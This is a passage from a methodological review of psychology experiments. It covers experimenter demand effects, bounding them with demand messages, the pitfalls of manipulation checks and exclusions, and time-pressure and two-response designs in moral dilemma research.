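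If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter are below zero, meaning that participants who know the hypothesis shift their answers away from it. About a third are above 0.36, the average effect of the primes on instrumental harm.

So one can't correct a published result by subtracting the average demand effect of 0.21. If a manipulation really shifts moral judgments by 0.3, researchers would report 0.8 with a demand effect of 0.5, and would find nothing with one of −0.3. Coles and colleagues conclude that demand characteristics can produce false positives and false negatives, and can inflate or shrink real effects. Demand effects also vary within studies, so a small one on one question is only weak evidence that the effect is small on another question in the same survey.

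### Three online experiments, one with a moral dilemma

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant individual study. The researchers recruited 2,254 people on Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, for three preregistered experiments: a dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to give to someone else; a moral dilemma; and a test of an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. In each experiment, they told the hypothesis to a random set of participants and told the others nothing about it.

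Participants who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected, but not detectably how much they gave, how they judged the dilemma or what attitudes they reported.

If each experiment had about 750 people in two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. If the true effect was that size in all three experiments, the chance of missing it every time was only about 1%. An effect of d = 0.1 could easily have gone undetected, though. The results are good evidence that people who answer a dilemma online don't change their judgment much just because they know what the researchers predict.

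### Why survey participants may be poor helpers

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, ran a larger test in political science. They repeated five well-known experimental designs with more than 12,000 people. One tested whether people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party by having them choose between items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Before choosing, some people read that the researchers expected this preference. In one version, others read that the researchers expected the opposite because people like to be open-minded.

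Mummolo and Peterson tested whether telling participants the hypothesis made an experiment's effect bigger. They compared the effect among informed participants with the effect among uninformed ones, and found no sign that informed participants helped to confirm the hypothesis. The one borderline result went in the opposite direction, and it didn't recur when they repeated that experiment.

The researchers then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on attitudes to war and by about 5 points in one on welfare. In samples from a commercial survey company, even the bonus made no difference. So some Mechanical Turk workers can produce a demand effect, but they did so only when they had an incentive.

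Telling participants the hypothesis shifts their answers little, partly because many of them don't take it in. Without being told, an average of 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first two surveys, stating it raised that share by only 10 to 22 points. If only those extra people tried to help, and each moved their answers by half a standard deviation, the average shift would be about 0.1 standard deviations at most. The emotion induction is harder to miss, because Capraro and colleagues repeated the instruction above every statement.

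Mummolo and Peterson also point out that participants in a typical survey experiment would find it difficult to help confirm the hypothesis. They see one version of the materials and have to work out what the other version was and which answer would widen the difference between the groups. This is a good reason to expect small demand effects in most surveys, but it hardly applies to explicit primes, because their wording reveals both conditions.

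### Face to face

The results were different when a person told participants the hypothesis. In *The good-subject effect*, Nichols and Maner (2008) had a confederate, someone secretly working for them, tell 100 participants the study's supposed hypothesis before it began. The participants then did a laboratory task in which they could support or undermine that hypothesis. They tended to support it, though this depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter.

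Nichols and Maner also found signs that suspicion probes, the questions researchers ask at the end of a study to find out what participants knew or guessed, may not work. Everyone in their study had heard the hypothesis, so they could check whether participants would admit knowing it. Researchers often report that hardly anyone guessed the purpose of a study and exclude the few who did, but this is weak evidence against a demand effect if participants who know the purpose don't admit it.

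### Mentioning a result and asking for it

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, compared two kinds of message in eleven tasks from economics, including dictator games, investment choices and a tedious typing task. About 19,000 people took part in their seven experiments.

The weak message read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give more (or less) than they normally would. The strong message read "You will do us a favor if you" give more (or less). The researchers measured the difference in giving between the "more" and "less" groups, which they call sensitivity.

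| Message | Average sensitivity (standard deviations) | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: "we expect" | 0.13 | about 0 to 0.29 |
| Strong: "do us a favor" | 0.60 | 0.23 to 1.06 |

Strengthening the message changed dictator-game giving much more than it changed players' beliefs about what the researchers hoped to find, so it didn't work mainly by making the researchers' wishes clearer. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) reported these beliefs in an earlier version of the paper. With the weak messages, 54% of the "more" group and 23% of the "less" group thought the researchers hoped for generous giving. With the strong messages, the figures were 65% and 24%, so the gap in beliefs was only about a third larger. But the "less" group gave 17% less than the "more" group with the weak messages and 42% less with the strong ones, so the gap in giving more than doubled.

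People seem to change their answers more when a researcher asks them to than when they only know what the researcher expects. The null results from Woodley and colleagues, and from Mummolo and Peterson's surveys without a bonus, come from studies that only mentioned an expectation. Researchers who use explicit primes also make a request, but they ask participants to rely on intuition or deliberation, not to give a particular answer.

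Later results for the strong message are much smaller. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) used the "favor" wording with 236 students, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people on Prolific, asking for higher or lower answers in eight decisions about lotteries, saving and donations to a food bank. Compared with no message, the request for higher answers raised them by 0.15 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk and 0.10 on Prolific, and the request for lower answers reduced them by 0.08 and 0.10. Sensitivity was therefore about 0.2, a third of the earlier figure. Among the students, the request for higher answers had a marginal effect, and the request for lower answers had no significant effect.

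Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the pool of workers may have changed since 2016 and 2017, or that their design or quality controls explain the difference. The students belonged to a laboratory's usual pool but took part online with recorded instructions, so their results don't contradict what Nichols and Maner found in person.

De Quidt and colleagues also tested whether people shift their answers more when they aren't paid based on them, as with moral ratings. Participants who made hypothetical choices responded to the messages about as much as those who played for money. The stakes were low, at around a dollar, but the result is some evidence against the assumption that answers shift more when no money is at stake. Women responded more than men to the strong messages, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and a representative American panel responded about as much as Mechanical Turk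 workers.

### Putting bounds on a result

De Quidt and colleagues designed these messages to test the results of other experiments. No one can observe how participants would have answered if they had no idea what the researchers wanted. But if a researcher pushes answers up and then down, more strongly than any cue already in the study does, the answer without demand must lie between the two results.

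To apply this to a comparison between two groups, the researcher gives some people in each group the "more" message and others the "less" message. The bounds combine them in the most and least favourable ways:

- Lower bound = first group told "less" − second group told "more"
- Upper bound = first group told "more" − second group told "less"

Take the reason and emotion groups from the invented example in the first section, which averaged 4.4 and 3.7 on instrumental harm. Suppose the researchers now add weak messages saying that they expect people to agree more, or less, than they normally would:

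| Group | Told "less" | No message | Told "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Emotion | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The observed difference is 0.7 points, with a lower bound of 4.3 − 3.9 = 0.4 and an upper bound of 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9. Participants' efforts to help the researchers could therefore account for up to 0.3 of the 0.7 points. Both bounds have sampling error, so a real study would need a confidence interval around the whole range.

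De Quidt and colleagues used weak and strong demand messages to bound the effect of pay on effort in a typing task. People pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and earned either nothing extra or one cent per 100 points. Pay raised effort by 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with the weak messages and by 0.23 to 1.21 with the strong ones, so both ranges exclude zero.

For published studies, the bounds are easier to calculate if answers without a message fall halfway between the answers with each of the two messages. The lower bound is then the observed effect minus the two groups' average sensitivity, and the upper bound is the observed effect plus that average. The table applies this method to the primes' average effect of 0.36 on instrumental harm, using sensitivities from the economic tasks.

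| Borrowed sensitivity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (de Quidt and colleagues, weak) | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 (Winichakul and colleagues, strong, online) | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 (de Quidt and colleagues, strong) | −0.24 | 0.96 |

A wish to help the researchers could explain the whole effect only if participants shifted their answers as much as de Quidt and colleagues' participants did when asked for a favour. A shift that large seems unlikely for most participants, but de Quidt and colleagues' figures come from other tasks and are a poor substitute for measuring sensitivity on the moral statements themselves.

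### When the bounds can be trusted

The method assumes that people generally don't do the opposite of what researchers want. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having about 1,000 people make the same choice twice, the second time with a strong message. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. This approach also suggests that researchers can get bounds with little extra effort by repeating a few questions at the end of a study with a message added. Sensitivities measured this way were close to those from separate groups. On moral questions, though, people may stick to their first answer to look consistent.

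The messages must also be more informative than the cues already in the study. This is plausible for a time limit but less certain for an emotion induction, so a cautious researcher would use the strong message there and accept wider bounds.

A further condition is that the message must not change what participants actually think about the question. This could fail with moral judgments. If participants are told "We expect people to agree less" with a statement that harming an innocent person is right, they may take this as a report of what decent people believe. The message could then persuade even someone who has no interest in pleasing the researchers.

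Researchers who want a single estimate instead of a range can give every participant in both groups the same message. If everyone believes it, the groups no longer differ in what they think the researchers want, so this belief doesn't bias the comparison as long as both groups are equally willing to go along with it. A researcher can't honestly predict both higher and lower scores for the same study, so de Quidt and colleagues make each prediction about participants "who are shown these instructions". Because the instructions include the message, both predictions are sincere.

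To test whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a result, Winichakul and colleagues compared groups that had received opposite requests, chosen to cancel a known effect. Among the students, for example, matching each donation raised the amount the food bank received by $8.62. Matched donors asked to give less still raised $6.20 more for the food bank than unmatched donors asked to give more. None of the three effects they tried to cancel disappeared or reversed in any of the samples.

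Earlier research had found no difference in the fourth comparison, but the opposite requests produced false positives there in the two larger online samples. This matters for very large studies of small effects, because with about 1,600 people per group, a demand effect of 0.1 would be statistically significant four times out of five.

### What these studies leave out

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review this research and judge that the likely impact of demand is limited. They think that good design normally deals with the problem, and that bounding works well where doubts remain. The three of them had a hand in several of the studies described here, but the results from Woodley and colleagues and from Mummolo and Peterson point the same way. The average of 0.21 and its wide prediction interval fit less comfortably with a general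 all-clear.

In this literature, good design largely means hiding the hypothesis from participants. Researchers describe choices in neutral terms, show each participant only one condition, and keep answers anonymous. An explicit prime deliberately abandons neutral wording, so the review's optimistic conclusion may not apply to studies that use one.

The more serious gap is that all these studies measure what people do when they know which result the researchers want. Participants who follow an instruction by acting out a lay theory (route L) needn't know or care what the researchers want. Woodley and colleagues' experiments included no such instruction, so participants who ignored the hypothesis just gave their own answers. In a priming study, participants who ignore the hypothesis can still follow the instruction to "Rely on emotion".

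Bounding can't detect this behavior either. Suppose everyone in the emotion group plays an emotional person, everyone in the reason group plays a rational one, and none of them cares what the researchers hope to find. Telling them that the researchers hope for higher or lower scores would then not change their answers. Both bounds would equal the observed difference, and the result would look robust to demand even though the primes hadn't changed how anyone thought.

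## How to check that a manipulation changed thinking

Researchers usually check whether a prime changed how participants thought by asking them to rate how much they relied on reason and how much on feelings. But participants who have just read an explicit prime can tell which answer is expected. A participant who has read "Rely on emotion" above nine statements in a row will probably say that she relied on emotion, even if she only answered as she thought an emotional person would. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, pointed out that participants tend to do what researchers tell them, so "to demonstrate this would prove little".

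A better check measures something participants can't produce just by agreeing with the prime. Researchers usually use reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball question. If a prime makes people more reflective, they should solve more of these problems.

### What people report and what they get right

Isler and Yilmaz used both kinds of check in a preregistered online experiment with 3,667 people in the UK. They randomly assigned the participants to 18 conditions of about 200 each. Fourteen conditions were designed to make people either more intuitive or more reflective. In two others, participants answered everything twice, first quickly and then slowly. The last two were controls, one with no extra task and one in which people first described an object in four sentences.

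All participants answered five multiple-choice problems, and the number of correct answers measured actual reflection. In one problem, participants read that all living things need water and that roses need water, and had to say whether it follows that roses are living things. It doesn't, but "yes" is tempting because roses are alive. Right after the problems, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they had relied on reason and on "feelings or gut-reactions", which gave a score for self-reported reflection.

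The table shows each manipulation's effect (d) on the two scores, relative to the combined control groups. Negative values mean less reflection, and values between about −0.17 and 0.17 are not statistically significant.

| Manipulation | Actual reflection | Self-reported reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion induction | −0.53 | −1.65 |
| Time pressure, 5 seconds | −0.46 | −0.80 |
| Time pressure, 10 seconds | −0.38 | −0.62 |
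| Memory task, five dots | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Memory task, four dots | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Intuition recall prime | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Reason induction | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Reason recall prime | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Forced wait, 10 seconds | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forced wait, 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 20 pence per correct answer | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Written justification of each answer | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Short training in common biases | 0.31 | 0.01 |
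| Long training in common biases | 0.58 | 0.35 |

People who read the reason induction said they had been much more reflective, but they solved no more problems than the controls. With only the self-report check, a researcher would have ranked this prime as the best way to make people reflect. Training and even small payments improved performance, so the prime didn't fail for lack of room to improve. The reason group spent slightly longer on the problems (a median of 105 seconds, against 93 and 87 in the two control groups). Perhaps they tried harder without success, in which case extra time is a poor check too.

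The intuition recall prime also changed what people said about their thinking, but not how well they reasoned. The memory tasks reduced performance without participants noticing. Checking a manipulation with self-reports can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives. Across all participants, self-report and performance scores correlated at only 0.40.

Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, had reported similar results for 1,748 people. They used four different trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second). Neither a recall prime nor a request to wait 20 seconds improved performance. Debiasing training and written justification both improved it by 0.40 to 0.52, depending on the control group, but people who justified their answers didn't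 report being more reflective. The effect of justification was less than half as large in the later experiment, so its size is uncertain.

### Two readings of the emotion induction

Participants given the emotion induction averaged about 1.44 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.24 in the control groups. Isler and Yilmaz recommend the induction as the strongest of their techniques for making people rely on intuition. They also note that time pressure increased mistakes of every kind, whereas the emotion induction mainly increased the tempting wrong answers. If the emotion group had stopped paying attention, they would have made more of the other mistakes too.

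But a participant acting out emotion could also choose the tempting answer. The problems were multiple-choice, so "10 pence" was on the screen, below a reminder of "how intuitions can help". She could recognise 10 pence as the gut answer and click it because the researchers seemed to want gut answers, even if she suspected it was wrong.

The response times are slight evidence against participants having worked out each answer and then deliberately given a different one, which should have taken longer. The emotion group took a median of 76 seconds over the five problems, less than either control group. Someone could also act quickly, by picking whatever looked like the gut answer without trying to solve the problem. But skipping the calculation is more or less what it means to answer a reasoning problem intuitively.

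Acting and intuition are easier to tell apart when participants respond to moral statements, at least in principle, because they can play an emotional person without consulting their own intuitions. So even if the emotion induction makes people solve problems more intuitively, it may not change their moral thinking in the same way. Isler and Yilmaz warn that the techniques may not work the same way on other tasks, and say they don't know how the effective ones work.

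Researchers could use a surprise bonus to test whether a participant who answers 10 pence to the bat-and-ball problem has worked out the correct answer and is only acting. Right after she answers, they would offer her money to name the correct answer within three seconds. She could switch to five pence at once if she had already worked it out, but three seconds would rarely be enough to work it out from scratch.

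Researchers could also add problems whose tempting answer is correct. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00, people who go by their first impression will correctly say that the ball costs 10 pence. People who answer carelessly or pretend to be bad at logic should do worse than the controls on these problems too.

Researchers also have to decide where to put the reasoning problems in a moral judgment study. Putting them first may make all participants more reflective and reveal the study's purpose. If they come last, the prime may have worn off. Saribay, Yilmaz and Körpe (2020), in *Does intuitive mindset influence belief in God?*, put theirs after two sets of questions about belief and one about trust in intuition. When their recall prime had no clear effect on performance, they couldn't rule out that it had worked briefly. Testing the prime on separate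 people from the same pool is safer, though this still shows only how it affects performance on reasoning problems.

Participants' beliefs about a study can affect even physical measures of emotion, such as how much they sweat. Orne describes a lie-detection experiment in which participants tried to hide the number on a card from a machine that measured sweating. Some had read that only psychopaths and habitual liars can fool the machine, so they presumably wanted it to catch them. Others had read that intelligent, mature people can fool it. The researchers then told people, at random, that they had or hadn't fooled the machine, and repeated the test with a new number. Those told the result they didn't want now reacted more strongly to their number, without faking it. Participants who want to respond as the emotion text suggests may likewise have a real bodily reaction, and researchers can't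 tell from the measurement whether the prime or the participants' own expectations produced it.

### Why excluding people who fail a check is risky

Dropping participants who fail a manipulation check can make a prime appear to have an effect when it did nothing. Many researchers drop them anyway, which seems sensible because someone who ignored a prime can't show what it does. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped people because of a check taken after the treatment.

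Suppose that 300 people read the emotion induction and 300 read the reason induction. Each group contains 100 people of each type below, and the prime doesn't change anyone's approval of instrumental harm. (The numbers are invented.)

| Type | What they say guided them | Approval of harm | In the emotion group | In the reason group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelers | always emotion | 3 | kept | dropped |
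| Reasoners | always reason | 5 | dropped | kept |
| Obliging people | whichever the prime named | 4 | kept | kept |

- With everyone included, both groups average (3 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4.
- After the exclusions, the emotion group averages (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 and the reason group (5 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4.5.

Random assignment had made the groups alike, but the check removed different kinds of people from each. These exclusions created a difference of a full point, about twice what Capraro and colleagues found.

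Both groups lost a third of their members, so equal exclusion rates don't show that exclusions are harmless. Aronow and colleagues prove this with a similar example and illustrate it with a survey experiment on support for a nuclear strike. In two of its conditions, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed the check, but women made up about 25% of those who failed in the first and 64% in the second.

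Lower exclusion rates produce a smaller false difference. If feelers and reasoners each made up 18% of the sample, the false difference would be 0.44 points, and if each made up 7%, it would be 0.15. Those are the highest and lowest exclusion rates in Caviola and Capraro's three studies, though nobody knows whether the people they excluded differed this much in their views.

Dropping people who miss a time limit causes the same problem, as it did in the cooperation experiments. Isler and colleagues asked one group to wait at least 20 seconds before answering each of the four questions, and 45% answered too early at least once. Those who always waited got 2.70 questions right on average, and the rest got 2.02. The whole group averaged about 2.4, much the same as the control group, so the instruction to wait had no detectable effect. Dropping those who answered early would have made waiting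 appear to add 0.3 correct answers, an effect size (d) of nearly 0.3. Those who always waited probably scored higher because careful people both follow instructions and answer trick questions well.

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in the group they were assigned to. In the invented example, it correctly gives an effect of zero. But people who ignore a prime dilute its measured effect. If a prime lowers approval by 0.6 points among the two-thirds who follow it and does nothing to the rest, the analysis will show a drop of 0.4, which is the average effect of giving people the prime, whether or not they follow it.

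Some researchers estimate the larger figure by dividing by the share who complied (0.4 ÷ ⅔ = 0.6). Aronow and colleagues urge caution, because the calculation assumes that the treatment had no effect on anyone who failed the check. That assumption is doubtful for an explicit prime, since a participant may read the praise of emotion, lower her answer a little, and still say truthfully that she mostly used reason. Researchers also can't observe who changed their thinking, so they don't know which share to divide by.

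Researchers can exclude people who fail an attention check given before the prime and still have comparable groups, since the prime can't have affected who failed. The results then apply only to attentive people. When the check instead tests whether participants remember the prime, the prime can affect who fails. Saribay and colleagues dropped the 18% of students who couldn't correctly recall whether they had written about intuition or careful reasoning, which could have unbalanced the groups.

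Intention-to-treat analysis can't correct for participants who quit, because they leave no answers to analyse. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, about a third of the people who started either recall task didn't finish the study, compared with one person in the emotion induction group. The two recall groups may still be comparable with each other, but the people who stayed in them were probably more patient than the controls.

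### Adding a group with no instruction

A control group that receives no instruction shows which prime caused a difference. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, the emotion and reason groups differed in actual reflection by d = 0.55, and almost all of this came from the emotion induction. Without the control group, researchers could have attributed the same difference to better reasoning. Isler and Yilmaz conclude that the reason induction and short forced waits "merely work as control groups".

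In Caviola and Capraro's supplementary study, people who read the reason induction favoured humans over animals more than people with no instruction did. This is puzzling if the induction doesn't improve reasoning. People may already try to reason about logic puzzles but not about chimpanzees, so the prime could affect their thinking more on the moral questions. Or they may have given the answer they expected from a rational person. Comparing them with the control group can't show which explanation is right.

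Ideally, an experiment has two control groups, as Isler and Yilmaz's did. One goes straight to the questions, and the other first does a neutral task about as long as the prime. Comparing the two shows whether reading or writing has an effect by itself. Isler and Yilmaz found similar results in both, so they could combine the groups.

Adding a control group also makes a study more expensive, because comparing each prime with it takes a larger sample. A study needs about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.36, the average difference between Capraro and colleagues' primed groups on instrumental harm. If the two primes shift judgments equally in opposite directions, each primed group differs from the control group by only 0.18, and detecting that takes about 480 people per group.

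### Asking what the study was about

Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they think the study was testing. Saribay and colleagues asked this as an open question, and added another about whether participants had noticed a connection between the study's parts. Open questions are better than a list of options because they don't suggest a hypothesis to people who hadn't thought of one.

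But participants have a reason to hide what they have worked out about the study. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants suspect that knowing too much will spoil their data, and researchers don't want to lose the data either. The researcher may then ask, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" and accept the expected "no". An online form with neutral wording removes the influence of the researcher's tone of voice, but participants may still hide what they know to avoid spoiling their data.

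Even honest answers about a study's hypothesis are hard to interpret. In an early study, Orne found an effect only among participants who could state the hypothesis. This may reflect a demand effect, or attentive people may be both better at guessing a hypothesis and more affected by the treatment. Some participants may also work out the hypothesis by noticing that their answers changed. Because the prime can influence who guesses correctly, excluding correct guessers creates the same bias as excluding people who fail any other check given after the prime.

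The question also misses participants who act out a lay theory without thinking about the hypothesis. Asking participants how they decided what "relying on emotion" meant for the statement about harming an innocent person would be more useful. Some might admit that they imagined what an emotional person would say. If few admitted this, it would prove little, since people may do it without knowing.

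### Asking other people to predict the answers

Asking people who haven't taken the survey may be more informative than asking participants, who have their own answers to defend. Orne's quasi-controls are comparison groups that help researchers judge how much of a result the experimental situation could produce by itself. One quasi-control for explicit primes is the prediction test, in which people who haven't taken the survey guess how someone who had read the prime would answer.

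Each predictor should see only one text, because someone who sees both may exaggerate the contrast. The predictors should come from the same pool as the real participants, and a bonus for accuracy would encourage them to take the task seriously. Another group could respond to the statements while pretending to be an emotional or a rational person, in case people act out a stereotype differently from how they describe it.

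The size of the predicted difference is useful as well as its direction. Capraro and colleagues found a difference of about half a point on instrumental harm. If predictors expected 1.5 points, a third of participants acting fully on that belief could produce the whole result. If they expected 0.2 points, the belief would produce a difference of only 0.2 points even if every participant acted on it.

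The spread of real answers may give another clue. If a few people act on the prime and the rest ignore it, some scores should change a lot while most stay the same, so a primed group's answers may become more spread out. In the first study by Capraro and colleagues, the standard deviation for instrumental harm was 1.76 in the reason group and 1.18 in the intuition group. But the groups were much closer in the next two studies (1.37 and 1.47, then 1.56 and 1.47), so the first gap may have been chance. Without an unprimed group, it also isn't clear which spread was unusual.

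The prediction test that Capraro and colleagues propose in their footnote is meant instead to find out whether people can direct their own thinking. On that view, correct predictions might show that people understand how their own minds work, whereas for Orne they show that people could have produced the result without changing how they think. Both could be true, because a lay theory of emotion may well be accurate.

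Wrong predictions are therefore easier to interpret than right ones because they suggest that participants were not just acting out a shared belief about emotion.

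## Using time limits

Greene's account predicts that fewer people will approve of pushing the man off the footbridge when they have only a few seconds to answer. A time limit lets researchers test this without mentioning intuition, emotion or reason to participants.

Recording how long people take to answer is a poor substitute for setting a time limit. People who approve of pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma tend to answer more slowly, but *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Baron and colleagues suggesting that any rare answer takes longer. When a dilemma splits people evenly, those who approve and those who refuse take about equally long.

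### Setting the clock

The clock should start only after participants have read the case. If it also covers reading, slow readers have less time to think, and some will skip part of the text. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, showed each dilemma on one screen for up to 35 seconds and put the question on the next. Participants took about 27 seconds to read a dilemma, and the countdown began only after that.

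The drawback is that participants can start deliberating while they read the first screen. A researcher can limit this by showing the proposed sacrifice only with the question.

Isler and Yilmaz suggest choosing the limit by first measuring how long people take without time pressure. It also helps to know how long people need just to read the question and click. Suppose that pilot participants need 3 seconds for that and take a median of 9 seconds to answer without a limit. A limit of 5 or 6 seconds would let nearly everyone answer while giving most of them less time than they would normally take. *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning problems, set the limit at 3 seconds because pre-testing had shown that people needed about that long to read, move the mouse and click.

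*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* notes that there is no established threshold for how short a time limit must be to prevent deliberation. To be safer, it cut its deadline from 6 seconds to 5.5 in a second study.

A visible countdown probably helps people answer in time, but some may watch it instead of thinking about the dilemma. The same researchers used a milder signal, turning the screen yellow 1.5 seconds before the deadline. If one group sees a countdown, the comparison group should too.

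Researchers also have to decide in advance how to handle late answers. If the software accepts them, everyone stays in the analysis, but some answers in the time-pressure condition won't be hurried. Two-thirds of the players under time pressure in Bouwmeester and colleagues' cooperation study missed the limit. If the software refuses late answers, all the remaining answers are fast, but the people who missed the limit may differ systematically from those who met it. Practice questions should reduce the problem under either rule.

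### What participants can guess

As in the cooperation games, participants under a time limit can tell that the study involves speed, but they can't easily tell which answer the researchers expect from fast people. They may also have no lay theory about speed to act out, since the predictions of cooperation that Levine and colleagues collected didn't depend on how quickly people thought a player had decided. People might still believe that speed affects decisions about harm, which researchers can check with the same kind of prediction test.

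Careless wording, such as a reminder to "Carefully consider your answer", can undo this advantage. In their second experiment, Suter and Hertwig set no time limit and told one group to answer "as quickly and intuitively as possible", which is effectively an explicit prime. Neutral instructions would give only the rule, for example that participants have up to 6 seconds, or that the answer buttons will appear after 20 seconds.

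### Suter and Hertwig's two experiments

In the first experiment, 67 psychology students in Basel judged ten dilemmas. Half had 8 seconds to answer each question, and the others had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In the second, 80 students answered at their own pace after reading an instruction either to be quick and intuitive or to deliberate for as long as they liked. The table shows how often the students refused to approve the sacrifice.

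| Type of dilemma | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | Told to be quick and intuitive | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on harm, as a means | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Hands-on harm, as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Harm at a distance | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the differences in the first row are significant (p = .011 and .034). Greene's account predicts this, since hands-on harm as a means should cause the strongest aversion. But the first row comes from three dilemmas, and with 67 people a difference had to be at least about half a standard deviation to reach significance.

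Deliberation also may not have caused the difference. Students under the limit answered in less than 3 seconds on average, so the 8-second limit may hardly have constrained them. Suter and Hertwig also tested a group of 34 who spent the 3 minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. This group refused 31% of the time, the same rate as those who had spent the 3 minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought overcame the first reaction. A simpler possibility is that not being rushed matters, whether or not people use the time to reason.

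### Larger studies

Tinghög and colleagues gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people: students in laboratories in Sweden and Austria, and American adults online. One group had to answer within 35 seconds, with a timer on the screen, and the other had to wait at least 35 seconds. In a separate experiment, 311 Swedish students answered with or without a mental burden. The table shows how many approved of the sacrifice.

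| Dilemma | Time pressure | Forced wait | Mental burden | No burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes (redirecting poisonous gas) | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat (the victim will die anyway) | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat (revised) | – | – | 23% | 18% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Tinghög and colleagues conclude that intuitive states don't influence moral decisions, because neither average difference is significant (p = .10 and .11). But a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of time pressure on approval runs from −1 to 7 points, so if time pressure lowers approval, as Greene's account predicts, it probably does so by no more than about 1 point. In the footbridge dilemma, where his account predicts the largest drop, time pressure raised approval by 10 points (p < .001), a d of roughly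 0.35. Capraro and colleagues' primes had an effect of about the same size on instrumental harm, but in the opposite direction.

The timing was not ideal for testing the account, though. Each dilemma was on a single screen, so the 35 seconds had to cover both reading and answering. If participants read about as fast as Suter and Hertwig's, those under time pressure had about 8 seconds left to answer, and the other group could answer after about 8 seconds of thought. The manipulation check doesn't settle whether this contrast was large enough. In a separate session, people chose between two bowls of jellybeans, one with more winning beans and the other with a better chance of winning. Those under time pressure chose the worse bowl more often (33.8% against 18.3%), but they had 7 seconds to choose and the others had to wait 20.

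The burden experiment is weaker evidence. Some students only had to ignore words that appeared during a silent seven-minute video, a task meant to tire them before they answered. Others watched the video and then remembered strings of seven digits while they answered, and the comparison group remembered easy strings. With 311 people, Tinghög and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of 0.32 or more, and the average difference was in the direction Greene's account predicts.

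Participants also made four choices between keeping a small sum and donating it to charity. Neither time pressure nor cognitive load changed how often they donated. Men approved of the sacrifices more often than women did (53.0% against 44.2%), a bigger gap than either manipulation produced.

Later studies have not supported the prediction either. In *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) ran four online experiments with about 2,260 people in total and found that very short time limits increased utilitarian answers. But they combined the limits with instructions to think fast or to consider the scenario carefully, so their manipulation was partly an explicit prime.

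*Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi et al., 2024) reports that giving young adults at most 8 seconds to decide had no effect on which option they chose. People answered more slowly in trolley-like dilemmas, which the paper attributes to the effort of weighing costs and benefits. But if people needed that time to reach a utilitarian answer, the limit should have made such answers rarer.

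*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, a more recent paper on moral dilemmas, lists some time-pressure studies that found fewer utilitarian judgments, some that found more, and some that found no change. These mixed results weaken Capraro and colleagues' defence of their primes, because that defence depends on time pressure and memory tasks also lowering approval of harm.

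### Answering twice

In a two-response design, participants answer each question quickly and then again with as much time as they like. Researchers compare each person's two answers, so they need fewer participants and can see who changed their mind. Usually, participants must also remember a pattern of dots while giving the first answer, which makes deliberation even harder.

Bago and De Neys used this design for moral dilemmas in four studies published in 2019. In more than 70% of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been utilitarian too. If utilitarian answers came from correcting a first refusal, most of those first answers would have been refusals.

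An invented example with 100 people shows how to read such a figure:

| | Finally approve | Finally refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First approve | 45 | 5 |
| First refuse | 15 | 35 |

Of the 60 people who finally approve, 45 (75%) had approved from the start. The baseline for comparison is 50%, because half of all first answers were approvals and that is the share we would expect if people's first and final answers were unrelated.

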